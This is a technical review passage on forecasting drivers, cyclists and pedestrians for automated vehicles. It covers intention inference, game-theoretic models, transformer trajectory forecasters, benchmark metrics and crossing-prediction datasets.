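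Some errors in the model would do little harm. For example, if a driver has seen the ego vehicle but breaks the yielding rule and goes anyway, braking is still the right response, even though the filter will probably misclassify the driver as not having seen it.

Another problem is that Hamlet and Crane did not test a rule that brakes once the waiting car has moved half a metre to the left, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from modelling what the driver has seen. If the waiting car accelerates at 2 m/s² and has to cover 5 m to reach the ego vehicle's lane, it takes 2.2 seconds to get there. The half-metre rule would brake 1.5 seconds sooner than one that waited for the car to enter the lane, without inferring anything about the driver's beliefs.

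A driver can also see a car but misjudge it. *Considering Human Factors in Risk Maps for Robust and Foresighted Driver Warning* (2023) describes a warning system that models this mistake in its own driver. In one junction case, the driver assumed that a fast car was moving slowly, and the system warned 2.9 seconds earlier because it detected the error.

### Comparing intended and expected manoeuvres

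An alternative is to ask whether the driver is about to do something they shouldn't, whatever the reason. Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán (2012), in *Evaluating Risk at Road Intersections by Detecting Conflicting Intentions*, start from accident studies that attribute 89% of intersection accidents to driver error. Their software estimates two hidden variables for each driver: the intended manoeuvre I and the expected manoeuvre E, which is what the traffic rules require in the present situation. It treats a mismatch as danger. At a junction, the risk is

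P(I = go and E = stop | observations so far)

To estimate E for a car approaching a give-way line, the software projects when that car and each car with priority will reach the junction. It then takes the shortest gap available and calculates the probability that it is too short, using a statistical model of the gaps drivers accept. It estimates I mainly from speed, since drivers who mean to stop slow down differently from those only slowing for the bend.

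*Intention-Aware Risk Estimation for General Traffic Situations, and Application to Intersection Safety* (Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán, 2013) presents a later version in which the expected manoeuvre also influences the estimate of the intended one, because drivers usually do what the rules require. This matters because treating each car independently exaggerates the risk of collision. *Modelling Dynamic Scenes at Unsignalised Road Intersections*, an earlier paper on the same problem, argues that this exaggeration is large enough in common situations to make such estimates impractical for driver-assistance systems.

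The method does not need to predict full trajectories. With 400 particles for two vehicles, it ran ten times a second on an ordinary dual-core computer of the time. The 2013 tests simulated 240 collisions and 240 safe encounters at a junction with stop signs on the side roads. With a risk threshold of 0.3, the software detected every collision at least 0.6 seconds ahead and 80% of them at least two seconds ahead, with no false alarms. But the safe encounters always left at least three seconds between the two cars at the crossing point, so the tests did not show how the software handles smaller gaps that are still safe.

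Drivers who ran a stop sign approached too fast, so they were detected about a second earlier on average than drivers who stopped and then pulled out, who look the same as patient drivers until they accelerate. All the detections that gave less than 1.5 seconds of warning involved left turns across oncoming traffic, where no line on the road marks the place to wait and drivers vary widely in how they turn.

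The 2012 report also estimated how many of 320 simulated collisions each response could prevent. For drivers who stopped and then pulled out, automatic braking by the car that pulled out would have prevented 98.2%, automatic braking by the car with priority 30.3%, and a warning to the driver with priority 3.0%. In Hamlet and Crane's scenario, the automated vehicle has priority and can apply only its own brakes, so the relevant figure is 30.3%, far below the 98% in their test.

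Much of this difference comes from the two studies' counting methods. Lefèvre and colleagues counted a collision as avoidable only if the detection came earlier than the time the car needs to stop, which at 50 km/h is 2.4 seconds with a 0.4-second delay and braking at 7 m/s². The car covers only 19 m while stopping, which it would have travelled in 1.4 seconds at its original speed. A detection 1.4 seconds ahead is therefore enough, and 30.3% is too low. Slowing down without stopping can also give the other car time to clear the lane, and Hamlet and Crane counted those escapes. However, some of the priority cars in the 2012 simulations were speeding, which makes stopping harder.

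The same researchers carried out 90 dangerous trials with real cars that exchanged their positions and speeds by radio. In every dangerous trial, a warning came early enough for the driver to brake, and 20 safe trials produced no false alarms. But the cars with priority kept to 40 km/h, and their drivers were ready to brake as soon as they heard the warning. Radio also provided each car's position and speed even where a camera or lidar would have had gaps in its view.

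Treating rule-breaking as danger also has disadvantages. A driver who rolls through a stop sign on an empty road counts as dangerous. The junction version ignores the opposite mismatch, where a driver who has priority stops unexpectedly, which can endanger the car behind.

### Inverse planning

Traffic rules cannot explain why a driver with priority sometimes slows to let someone in. Inverse planning starts instead from the idea that people choose actions that serve their goals, then works backwards from the actions to the goals. It assigns each possible action u a reward R, which depends on the situation x and on a hidden state φ, such as a goal, a driving style or a level of attention. The probability of the action is

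P(u | x, φ) = exp[R(x, u, φ)] / Σ exp[R(x, u′, φ)]

where the sum runs over all the actions u′ available. A better action is exponentially more likely, but a worse one is still possible. Once the driver has acted, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each φ as it does for a track.

Suppose waiting at the side road has a reward of −1 because of the delay. Pulling out has a reward of −4 for a driver who has seen the ego vehicle, because it is dangerous, and 0 for a driver who hasn't. The formula gives a 5% chance of pulling out for a driver who has seen the ego vehicle and a 73% chance for one who hasn't. If the two states were equally likely beforehand, there is a 94% probability that a driver who pulls out has not seen the ego vehicle, and a 78% probability that a driver who waits has seen it.

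Researchers usually learn the rewards from recorded driving through inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for rewards that would make the recorded choices close to the best available. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) learned them from demonstrations in a driving simulator. Their model rewards progress, staying near the lane centre and keeping away from other cars. To represent a distracted driver, they reduced the weight on avoiding collisions.

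Attentive and distracted drivers behave much alike until something requires a reaction. Sadigh and colleagues therefore had the ego vehicle provoke a reaction by edging towards the other driver's lane, braking slightly in front of them or inching into a junction. The software chose the movements expected to most reduce uncertainty about the driver's attention, while also giving weight to avoiding a collision. Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The software assigned an average probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when they were paying attention and 0.34 when they were not. These averages include runs in which the ego vehicle only watched. Probing gave more accurate estimates than watching, whether or not the driver was paying attention. When drivers turned out to be distracted, the ego vehicle backed off.

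The study did not establish whether people would accept being tested this way. Sadigh and colleagues also acknowledge that a driver's hidden state may change during an encounter, and that probing may itself make a defensive driver more aggressive.

### Drivers who respond to one another

When two drivers meet, the best choice for each depends on what the other does, and game theory provides ways to predict both choices together. In a leader–follower game, the ego vehicle calculates the other driver's best response to each plan it considers, then picks the plan with the best outcome for itself given that response. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that works this way. The ego vehicle merged behind the other driver when it treated them as a moving obstacle, but merged in front and counted on them to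 brake when it took their response into account. It also learned to back up slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first, although nobody had programmed this as a signal. A user study in the paper suggested that people do respond as intended. This kind of plan depends on first establishing what the driver has seen, because a driver who has not noticed the ego vehicle won't brake for it.

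A leader–follower game requires someone to move first, and in traffic it is often unclear who that is. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, look for a Nash equilibrium instead, a set of plans in which no driver can do better by changing only their own. They also drop the assumption that every driver is selfish. Each driver has a social value orientation, an angle φ that sets how much weight they give to another driver's reward:

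g = r₁·cos φ + r₂·sin φ

Here r₁ is the driver's own reward, r₂ is the other driver's, and g is what the driver tries to maximise. An angle φ of 0° describes an egoist, 45° someone who values both rewards equally, and 90° a pure altruist. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss. If slowing down would reduce an oncoming driver's reward by 2 units and increase a turning driver's by 5, the oncoming driver yields when 5·sin φ exceeds 2·cos φ, which is true for angles between about 22° and 90°.

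To estimate the angle, the software predicts a trajectory for each candidate value and compares it with what the driver actually does. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges recorded on a US motorway. Compared with a baseline that treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes, modelling the drivers as egoists in a game reduced the mean squared position error by only 5%. Giving each driver the fixed angle that best fit the encounter reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle continuously reduced it by 25%. A 25% reduction in squared error corresponds to a reduction of about 13% in distance.

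Most of the improvement came from the angle rather than the game, but the angle does not behave like a stable personality trait. In the merge the paper describes in detail, the driver in the main lane was egoistic at two seconds, became more cooperative by five seconds while dropping back, and became egoistic again after the other car had merged. The estimate partly restates what the driver is already doing. In a simulated merge, the estimate also remained uncertain until the two cars began to affect each other, which left less time to use it. The method was tested on a left turn across oncoming traffic only in simulation, where two egoistic drivers drove on and an altruistic one slowed down.

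### When drivers are neither rational nor consistent

One objection to all these models is that drivers don't calculate rewards, and that the same driver may yield one day and not the next. Schwarting and colleagues reply that drivers don't need to calculate anything, as long as the model predicts what they do. That is a fair standard, but a modest average improvement in predicting ordinary merges does not show that predictions are reliable in the rare encounters that end in a crash.

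The exponential formula already allows for poor choices, and shrinking all the rewards allows for more of them. Halving the rewards in the side-road example lowers the probability that a driver who pulls out has not seen the ego vehicle from 94% to 77%. The conclusion therefore depends on how consistent the designers assume people to be. Random error is also a poor description of distraction. A driver looking at a phone still wants to avoid a collision, and may brake violently on looking up. The model of Sadigh and colleagues leaves out this sudden reaction, because it treats a distracted driver as one who cares less about collisions.

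Another reply is that much apparent irrationality is reasonable behaviour based on a false belief, as in Hamlet and Crane's network. Game-theoretic planners usually ignore this because they assume that every driver knows about every other. Kahn and colleagues relax the assumption with hypergames, in which each driver plays the game as they see it. If a lorry hides two cars from each other, each driver chooses a plan without considering the other, and the software checks whether the two plans collide. At a busy Canadian junction with more than 3,500 recorded vehicles, the recorded traffic produced only two such simulated collisions. Inserting extra vehicles that blocked drivers' views increased that number by 4,000%. Hypergames are therefore useful for finding situations where a planner's assumptions fail, but an ego vehicle on the road would still have to infer what each driver can see.

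A driver's beliefs do not explain every change in their behaviour, because people also learn. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested people who met the same robot more than 25 times, with 11 participants facing a drone and 20 driving a simulated car alongside an automated one. With earlier methods, the robot influenced participants in the first few encounters, but they then adapted and began to avoid or ignore it. A driver who has seen an automated car cut in several times may accelerate to keep it out, while a model that assumes fixed responses will still predict braking. Sagheb and colleagues instead treat the driver's strategy as a hidden variable that the robot's behaviour changes over time, and with their method the robot continued to influence people for longer.

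Few drivers on public roads meet the same car 25 times, but they may well meet 25 cars running the same software. If drivers learn that those cars always give way, their behavior will no longer match the recordings the software was trained on.

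## Neural networks that forecast several possible trajectories

The models described so far require someone to specify what drivers might intend, believe or value. A neural network can instead learn to forecast trajectories directly, given enough recorded traffic. It still has to represent "turns left" and "goes straight" as separate modes, and the leading designs differ mainly in how they do this.

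### One forecast, step by step

Motion Transformer ties each possible trajectory to a place where the road user might end up. In *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained it on a public dataset from Waymo, an American automated taxi company, to forecast eight seconds of movement from about one second of tracked movement.

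Suppose the target is a car approaching a junction at 10 m/s. The network receives the car's track, the tracks of other road users and the map as polylines (chains of points). Each map polyline covers about 10 m of lane or crossing. The software shifts and rotates the scene to put the target at the origin, facing forwards. A small network then turns each polyline into a list of 256 numbers.

Attention relates these lists to one another. The network computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for each polyline, and updates polyline i with the weighted sum

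Σ w_ij·v_j, where w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ exp(q_i·k_m/√d)

Here d is the length of the vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the polylines m being compared. Training adjusts how the network computes q, k and v, so that it can give a large weight to, for example, the lane a car is in. Shi and colleagues compared each polyline only with its 16 nearest neighbours. Comparing every pair was slightly less accurate with 256 map polylines and ran out of memory with 768.

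The next stage introduces the intentions. Shi and colleagues grouped the end points of recorded trajectories into 64 clusters and gave the centre of each cluster its own query. For the car in the example, one centre might lie 80 m straight ahead and another 30 m ahead and 40 m to the left. Six layers of attention then refine a trajectory for each query. In each layer, the query uses information from the other queries, the road users and the 128 map polylines closest to its current trajectory, so the left-turn query uses the map along the left turn.

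The output is a probability p_k for each query, plus a Gaussian for the car's position at each future moment. The predicted distribution of the position o at time t is

P(o, t) = Σ p_k · N(o; μ_k,t, Σ_k,t)

where μ is the centre of each Gaussian and Σ_k,t its spread. This is the same kind of weighted sum as in a bank of Kalman filters, but the weights can favour a left turn before the car starts to turn, because they also depend on the lane and the surrounding traffic. Finally, the software keeps the six most probable trajectories, skipping any that end within 2.5 m of one it has already kept.

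### Successors to Motion Transformer

Motion Transformer won Waymo's forecasting challenge in 2022, and *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025) lists two of its descendants, MTR++ and MTR v3, as the winners in 2023 and 2024. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) changed the model's queries by making the end points for vehicles depend on the scene. The gains it reports were for pedestrians, whose end points stayed fixed, so the change may have helped indirectly through parts of the network that all road users share.

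*Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that queries do not need to be tied to places. Its network learns its queries from scratch and processes tracks, map and traffic lights in a single encoder. Separate encoders for each kind of input were better only when the network had to run in less than 16 milliseconds.

*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates six possible trajectories, called modes, instead of producing 64 candidates and discarding most of them. It generates the modes in order, each taking account of the earlier ones. If the first goes straight, that favors a turn for the second. In training, the first mode that comes close enough to the recorded trajectory counts as correct and the rest count as wrong, which discourages duplicates. Generating the modes one at a time took 143 milliseconds, compared with 69 for a similar network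 that produced them together, so Zhou and colleagues also built a parallel version.

### Two cars and one gap

Forecasting each road user separately can give the right probabilities for each one but the wrong probabilities for what they do together. Suppose two cars approach a gap that only one can take, and car A takes it 60% of the time and car B the other 40%. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives a 24% chance that both take the gap, a 24% chance that neither does, and only a 16% chance that B goes while A waits, which actually happens 40% of the time. A joint forecast avoids this by assigning probabilities to combinations, here 60% to "A goes, B waits" and 40% to "B goes, A waits".

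Motion Transformer handled pairs by multiplying. It combined six trajectories for each road user into 36 pairs and kept the six most probable. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, instead built both trajectories together, half a second at a time. Their network is autoregressive, meaning that it feeds each step of its output back in before producing the next, as a language model does with words. Its vocabulary has 169 "motion tokens", each a small change in movement along two axes. The probability of a joint future is

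P(A₁, …, A_T | S) = Π_t Π_n P(a_t,n | all earlier tokens, S)

where S is the scene, A_t is the set of all tokens at step t and a_t,n is the token of road user n. If car A speeds up in one step, car B becomes more likely to brake in the next. Within a step the road users move independently, which is reasonable because drivers need at least half a second to release the accelerator when a car ahead brakes. The software generates hundreds of futures this way and groups them into six modes.

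When Seff and colleagues let two road users influence each other in the forecast, the rate at which their predicted trajectories overlapped fell from 4.04% to 2.92%. The network can also predict what one road user will do given another's trajectory. In one scene, it predicted that a pedestrian would most likely cross the road, but when given the trajectory of a turning car, it predicted that the pedestrian would wait.

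Such "what if" forecasts are useful to a planner only if each predicted step depends on the ego vehicle's past steps and not its future ones. Suppose the ego vehicle is stopped behind another car and the planner is testing a plan to drive forward. In recordings, the car behind usually moves because the car in front has moved. A network given the ego vehicle's whole future plan may therefore predict that the car in front will pull away, which would make the plan look safe. Giving the network the whole plan is thus more dangerous for planning, even though Seff and colleagues found that it improved the main accuracy score by 8.2% over separate forecasts, compared with 3.7% when the network was given only past steps.

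Autoregressive forecasts can also drift, because a small error in one step becomes part of the input to the next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, tested several ways of representing position in an autoregressive network. With the best one, the network's simulated futures still had a collision rate of 13.9% and an off-road rate of 17.5%. The researchers also found that defining tokens relative to each road user's heading improved accuracy, since the same turn then has the same token whichever way the road user is facing.

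### Half a million hours of driving

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied how much these networks improve with size and training data. They trained 84 versions of a network based on MotionLM, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Each version jointly forecast the motion of eight road users over the next 11 seconds.

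The loss, which is lower when the network gives a higher probability to what actually happened, fell with computing effort C according to

L(C) = a·C^b + L∞

with b negative. This is a power law plus a constant, so each doubling of effort helps less than the one before. L∞ may reflect how unpredictable people are, but Baniodeh and colleagues think that repeated training examples and the limited information in the inputs contribute too.

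The best number of parameters grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, where C is the amount of computation used for training. Ten times the computation therefore calls for a network about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as much data. Baniodeh and colleagues are describing the ratio of these exponents when they say that the model should grow about 1.5 times as fast as the dataset.

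Even so, the best networks were about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same amount of computation should be. One possible reason is that most driving is uneventful, so a great deal of data is needed to include enough unusual manoeuvres. Consistent with this, when Wang and colleagues increased their network from 5.3 to 11.6 million parameters on Waymo's much smaller public dataset, its fit improved on the training data but not on new data. Small networks also run faster in a vehicle.

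Larger networks made smaller errors when forecasting positions and failed less often in simulated driving, although other studies have found that these errors poorly predict driving performance.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to compare forecasters is an open-loop test, which scores forecasts against recorded trajectories without acting on them. Two common measures use only the trajectory closest to what happened. If ŷ_k,t is the position at time t in forecast trajectory k, and y_t is the true position,

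minADE = min over k of (1/T)·Σ_t ‖ŷ_k,t − y_t‖

minFDE = min over k of ‖ŷ_k,T − y_T‖

The first is the average distance along the whole trajectory and the second is the distance at the end. Negative log-likelihood also takes account of the probabilities:

NLL = −ln Σ_k p_k · Π_t N(y_t; ŷ_k,t, Σ_k,t)

Suppose a network assigns a total probability of 99% to five trajectories that go straight and 1% to one that turns left, and the car follows the left-turn trajectory exactly. Both minADE and minFDE are zero. They would also be zero if the network had assigned 50% to the left turn, but its NLL would be lower by ln 50, or about 3.9.

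A single left turn cannot show that a forecast of 1% was wrong, but the average NLL over many cases can. If 30% of cars in this position turn left, the choice of manoeuvre contributes an average of 0.61 to the loss of a network that forecasts 30%, and 1.39 to that of one that forecasts 1%. The two networks can have the same minADE, yet a planner that brakes when the chance of a car turning across its path reaches 10% would brake for the first forecast but not for the second.

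Measuring only the closest trajectory also hides how far off the others are. When Wang and colleagues generated 32 futures for each scene, the closest was 1.45 m from the truth on average, while the average over all 32 was 3.13 m.

Waymo's main score, soft mAP (mean average precision), uses the predicted probabilities only to rank trajectories, so halving every probability would leave the score unchanged. A trajectory counts as correct if it ends inside a window around the true end point, and the score is higher when a network ranks its correct trajectories above its incorrect ones. The score is averaged over types of movement, such as going straight or making a U-turn, so that common types do not dominate. Zhou and colleagues argue that the ranking is enough for a planner. It may be enough for choosing which future to consider first, but a planner needs the probabilities themselves to weigh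 the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of braking.

### Why the probabilities are often poor

Each recording shows only one of the futures that could have happened. Most networks therefore use winner-take-all training, which corrects only the predicted trajectory nearest to the recorded one and raises its probability. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this training amounts to sorting futures into clusters, and that it tends to split one intention among many trajectories.

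A network might divide a 60% chance of going straight among 12 trajectories at 5% each, and a 40% chance of turning left among four at 10% each. The six most probable trajectories would then be the four left turns and two that go straight. Rescaling their probabilities to add up to 100% raises the chance of a left turn from 40% to 80%. Wu and colleagues propose merging nearby trajectories and adding up their probabilities, which requires no retraining.

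An alternative is to train on NLL directly. Wu and colleagues warn that this often makes all the modes nearly identical, but *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026), published a month later, suggests that the problem can be avoided. Knoche and colleagues retrained an existing network, DONUT, on NLL, then used random samples from the predicted distribution to select six trajectories to suit each measure. For minFDE, they placed six end points so that the nearest one was as close as possible to a typical sample. For soft mAP, they repeatedly picked the end point most likely to score a hit that earlier picks would miss.

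In one comparison, the network trained on negative log-likelihood (NLL) had a minimum final displacement error (minFDE) of 1.22 m, worse than the winner-take-all version's 1.05 m. Selection reduced the NLL network's error to 1.02 m. Selection can also reveal bad distributions. It made the minFDE of another network, QCNet, much worse, probably because QCNet aligns its uncertainty with the car's last observed heading, which is the wrong direction once the road curves.

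### Results on the Waymo and Argoverse benchmarks

The table compares separate forecasts on Waymo's test set, averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds and over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. A miss means none of the six trajectories ended inside the window. Lower is better for every metric except soft mAP.

| Network | Soft mAP | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion Transformer (Shi and colleagues) | 0.422 | 13.5% | 1.22 m |
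| MotionLM, several networks combined (Seff and colleagues) | 0.451 | 10.6% | 1.12 m |
| MTR v3, several networks combined, with lidar data | 0.497 | 11.0% | 1.11 m |
| Mode-as-Sequence, single network (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.449 | 12.4% | 1.08 m |
| DONUT trained on NLL, selected for soft mAP (Knoche and colleagues) | 0.502 | 9.0% | 1.33 m |
| DONUT trained on NLL, selected for minFDE (Knoche and colleagues) | 0.165 | 12.0% | 1.03 m |

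The last two rows come from the same trained network. Its soft mAP is either the best in the table or by far the worst, depending on how its six trajectories are selected, so a single score is weak evidence of how well a network models traffic. The selection step also takes extra computing time, and Knoche and colleagues designed it for testing rather than for use in vehicles.

Argoverse 2, another large public benchmark, ranks networks by Brier-minFDE, which adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability given to the closest trajectory. Zhou and colleagues score 1.87 with a minFDE of 1.26 m, compared with 1.98 and 1.44 m for a combination of Motion Transformer networks. Their average penalty is therefore 0.61, the same as if they had always given the closest trajectory a probability of about 22%. The penalty cannot exceed 1, so the network that gave the left turn a probability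 of 1% would add only 0.98 to its score.

Joint forecasting is much harder. On Waymo's benchmark for interacting pairs, the miss rate was 44.1% for Motion Transformer, 41.2% for MotionLM and 37.8% for the parallel version of Mode-as-Sequence, which won the 2025 challenge. In more than a third of cases, none of the winner's six joint forecasts was accurate enough. Planners most need accurate forecasts when road users interact in this way.

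### Rare events, new cities and misleading tracks

Average scores barely reflect rare events. Suppose one car in 1,000 runs a red light, and a network's best forecast for it is wrong by 20 m instead of the usual 1 m. The network's average minFDE rises by only 1.9 cm, about the same as the margin by which Knoche and colleagues beat the previous best result in their comparison. Soft mAP gives extra weight to rare types of movement such as U-turns, but a car that runs a red light usually goes straight, which is the most common type.

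Good calibration would not solve this either. Abdel Madjid and colleagues stress that forecasts must allow for drivers who speed, cross solid lines or ignore red lights. A calibrated network would give running a red light a very low probability until the car failed to slow down, and the step that cuts the forecast to six trajectories would probably discard that trajectory. The planner then could not weigh its small probability against the severity of a crash.

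The benchmarks also give little evidence of whether a trained network would work in a new city. Good results on both Waymo and Argoverse show that a design can learn from either dataset, but not that a network trained in one place will work in another. Even the design may not carry over. In early tests by Knoche and colleagues, the NLL training that worked best on Waymo overfitted on Argoverse 2. Fixed end points are a likely weakness, since clusters from American junctions may suit large roundabouts badly, and the common paths through a junction are different in countries that drive on the left. Baniodeh and colleagues used recordings from cities including San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, but left the effect of the geographic mix to future work.

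An error of 0.5 m/s in a car's estimated speed, if carried forward, puts the forecast off by 4 m after eight seconds, which is twice the distance that counts as a miss on Argoverse 2. A network can use the map to correct part of this error, but one second of history gives it little data to average out the noise.

Winner-take-all training adds another source of instability, because a slight change in a trajectory can change which mode wins. Wu and colleagues found that similar trajectories can receive fluctuating probabilities, and Zhou and colleagues warn that unstable probabilities can make the ego vehicle's plan switch back and forth. Merging nearby trajectories should help when the probability moves among versions of the same left turn, but it will not help when a small change in the track moves probability from turning left to going straight.

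Other drivers could also cause such changes on purpose. Neural networks are often vulnerable to small changes in their input, which here includes other drivers' movements. A driver who discovered that a slight swerve makes automated cars brake could swerve deliberately to get through a junction first.

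## Pedestrians and cyclists

The map and a car's momentum rule out most of the paths it could take, but neither helps much in predicting where a pedestrian will go. A car at 50 km/h needs at least 12 m to stop, while someone walking at 1.4 m/s can stop or turn round within a step. Pedestrians also don't have to follow lanes, so in three seconds one could reach any point within about 4 m, which at the roadside includes both the pavement and the nearest lane. Abdel Madjid and colleagues add that pedestrians respond to their companions and to social norms as well as to traffic, and that children move differently from adults.

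The intention of a person waiting at the kerb is even harder to infer, because a stationary track fits someone about to step out, someone waiting for a bus and someone reading a message. Suppose the person stands 1 m from the ego vehicle's path and sets off with an acceleration of 1 m/s². They enter the path after 1.4 seconds, at the same moment that the vehicle, travelling at 50 km/h, would reach that spot. The person takes 0.6 seconds to move the first 20 cm, which is about the smallest movement that a tracker with 10 cm errors can distinguish from noise. By then the vehicle is 11 m away and needs nearly 15 m to stop, so it hits them at about 29 km/h. Recognising the intention 0.3 seconds sooner would have let the vehicle stop in time.

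### Whether someone will cross, and where they will walk

Crossing prediction estimates the probability that a person intends to step into the road within a given period. A planner also needs a trajectory forecast, because a person with a 95% chance of crossing could cross in front of the ego vehicle or wait and cross behind it. A single forecast trajectory can't replace the crossing probability, because it may end halfway between the paths for crossing and waiting.

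Landry and Akhloufi (2026), in *TrajFusionNet+*, use a trajectory forecast as evidence about crossing. Their network receives about half a second of video from the car, a box around the pedestrian in each frame, and the car's speed. It predicts whether the person will cross between one and two seconds later, as follows:

1. A transformer forecasts the pedestrian's box and the car's own speed over the next two seconds.
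2. The software draws the past and forecast boxes onto four of the video frames, and an image network processes the result.
3. From the same four frames, the software builds small graphs with the pedestrian at the centre. Links run to the two largest other pedestrians, the two largest vehicles, the middle of the road, and the nearest points of the road and the pavement.
4. The final layers combine all this into a probability of crossing.

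### The JAAD and PIE datasets

Most studies of crossing use two video datasets filmed from cars, JAAD (Joint Attention for Autonomous Driving) and PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation). The earlier Daimler recordings of 2014, which Fang and colleagues call pioneering, show only four pedestrians. JAAD has 346 clips and includes rain and snow. PIE has almost ten times as many frames and better measurements of the car's speed, but it covers only Toronto in clear weather, as *TrajFusionNet* (2025) notes.

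The crossing label in both datasets records what the person went on to do. PIE also has a separate label for intention (*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes*, 2025). PIE's creators asked people to watch the recordings and judge whether each pedestrian wanted to cross. Someone who wanted to cross but let the car go first therefore counts as intending to cross and as not crossing. Nobody asked the pedestrians themselves, so the intention label is an observer's opinion.

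Neither dataset has equal numbers of people who cross and people who don't. The smaller version of JAAD consists mainly of people who are crossing or about to cross, and the full version adds 2,100 pedestrians who are away from the road and not crossing. If 500 of 700 people in the smaller version cross, a program that always answers "crossing" is right 71% of the time on that version, and one that always answers "not crossing" is right 82% of the time on the full version.

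The usual measures treat such a program very differently:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

True positives (TP) and true negatives (TN) are correct predictions of "crossing" and "not crossing". False positives (FP) are false alarms, and false negatives (FN) are missed crossings. A program that always predicts "not crossing" has no true positives, so its F1 score is zero.

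These formulas also show roughly what share of PIE's test cases were crossings. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) lists an accuracy of 91% and an F1 score of 0.84 for PIP-Net, a network built for this task. Both figures can be true only if roughly a quarter to a third of the test cases were crossings. PIP-Net's accuracy is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "not crossing" would have been right about 70% of the time.

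Landry and Akhloufi deal with the imbalance in training by giving errors on the two classes different weights:

loss = −w₁·y·ln p − w₀·(1 − y)·ln(1 − p)

Here y is 1 for a crossing and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability. The weights stop the network from ignoring crossings, but they distort the probabilities, because the loss is lowest when the predicted odds equal the true odds multiplied by w₁/w₀. If 28% of the examples are crossings and the weights make both classes count equally, the odds rise by a factor of 2.6, so the network predicts 22% for a person whose true chance of crossing is 10%. If the planner uses a fixed braking threshold, the software has to reverse this distortion first.

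### What each cue adds

Position and speed are the basic cues, but they are hard to judge from a moving camera. If a car drives at 10 m/s and a person 30 m ahead and 3 m to the right walks towards its path at 1 m/s, they will collide in three seconds. Until then, the person stays in the same direction from the car and only grows larger in the image, whereas someone standing still at the same spot would drift towards the edge. A network that receives bounding boxes therefore also needs the car's speed to tell who is walking.

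Distance to the kerb helps separate people who could step out at once from those further back. Landry and Akhloufi measure it within the image, where a 1 m gap seen from 15 m away looks the same as a 2 m gap from 30 m. The network needs other information, such as the height of the pedestrian's bounding box, to distinguish them.

Head orientation matters because it indicates whether the person has seen the car. Kooij and colleagues combined it with the person's distance to the kerb and how close the person and the car would come to each other, reasoning that people who see a car on a collision course will usually stop. But in an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, a head 30 m away is only about 8 pixels high. This may be enough to show which way the head is facing, but not where the eyes are looking.

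Azarmi and colleagues measured the effect of several cues with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images and text. They gave it 16 video frames with a red box around the pedestrian, asked whether the person intended to cross, and then added information to the question. The descriptions of the car's speed in the table are alternatives, each added to the prompt about posture.

| Information in the question | Accuracy | F1 |
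|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54% | 0.51 |
| Instruction to observe posture, limbs and body orientation | 62% | 0.60 |
| The car's speed as a number | 64% | 0.62 |
| The car's motion in words | 70% | 0.69 |
| The change in the car's speed over a stated number of seconds | 72% | 0.71 |

The instruction about posture raised GPT-4V's accuracy by eight percentage points but added no new data, since the body was already visible in the video. Giving the car's speed as a number helped little, while describing its motion helped as much as the posture instruction. The researchers appear to have tested the prompts on the same 365 clips they used to select the wording, so the results are probably somewhat inflated.

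Questions about a pedestrian's "desire" or "tendency" also produced worse results than questions about posture and movement, and step-by-step instructions produced the best. This sensitivity to wording is a drawback in a safety system, because two engineers could phrase a question differently and get different answers from the same model about the same pedestrian.

Group behaviour is harder to isolate. People walking together usually cross together, so when one steps out, a companion is more likely to follow. Landry and Akhloufi include other pedestrians in their graph, but choose them by their size in the image. A large figure may be a companion or a stranger closer to the camera.

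### Error rates and vision-language models

In Azarmi and colleagues' set-up, the software observes 16 frames and predicts the next 16, which cover 0.53 seconds at 30 frames per second. On the PIE dataset, PIP-Net was wrong 9% of the time and an older network, PCPA, was wrong 13% of the time. On FU-PIP, a smaller dataset of busy junctions, the error rates were 27% for PIP-Net and about 38% for PCPA. These rates are imprecise because FU-PIP has only 94 test cases, but the drop in performance is too large to be due to chance alone.

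As with lane changes, many of the alarms on a real street would be false. If half of PIP-Net's errors on PIE were misses and half were false alarms, it would detect 84% of crossings and wrongly flag 6% of the people who don't cross. If 20 out of 1,000 pedestrians were about to cross, it would flag 17 of them and about 60 of the others.

Landry and Akhloufi predict one to two seconds ahead, which is more useful for braking. They report better results than earlier networks on both JAAD and PIE, and warn that many of those networks perform much worse on a dataset they were not trained on. To address this, they train on both datasets together and test on each separately. This is a harder test than training and testing on a single dataset, but every test street still comes from a dataset used in training, so the results give little evidence of how the network would perform in a city with different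 crossings and habits.

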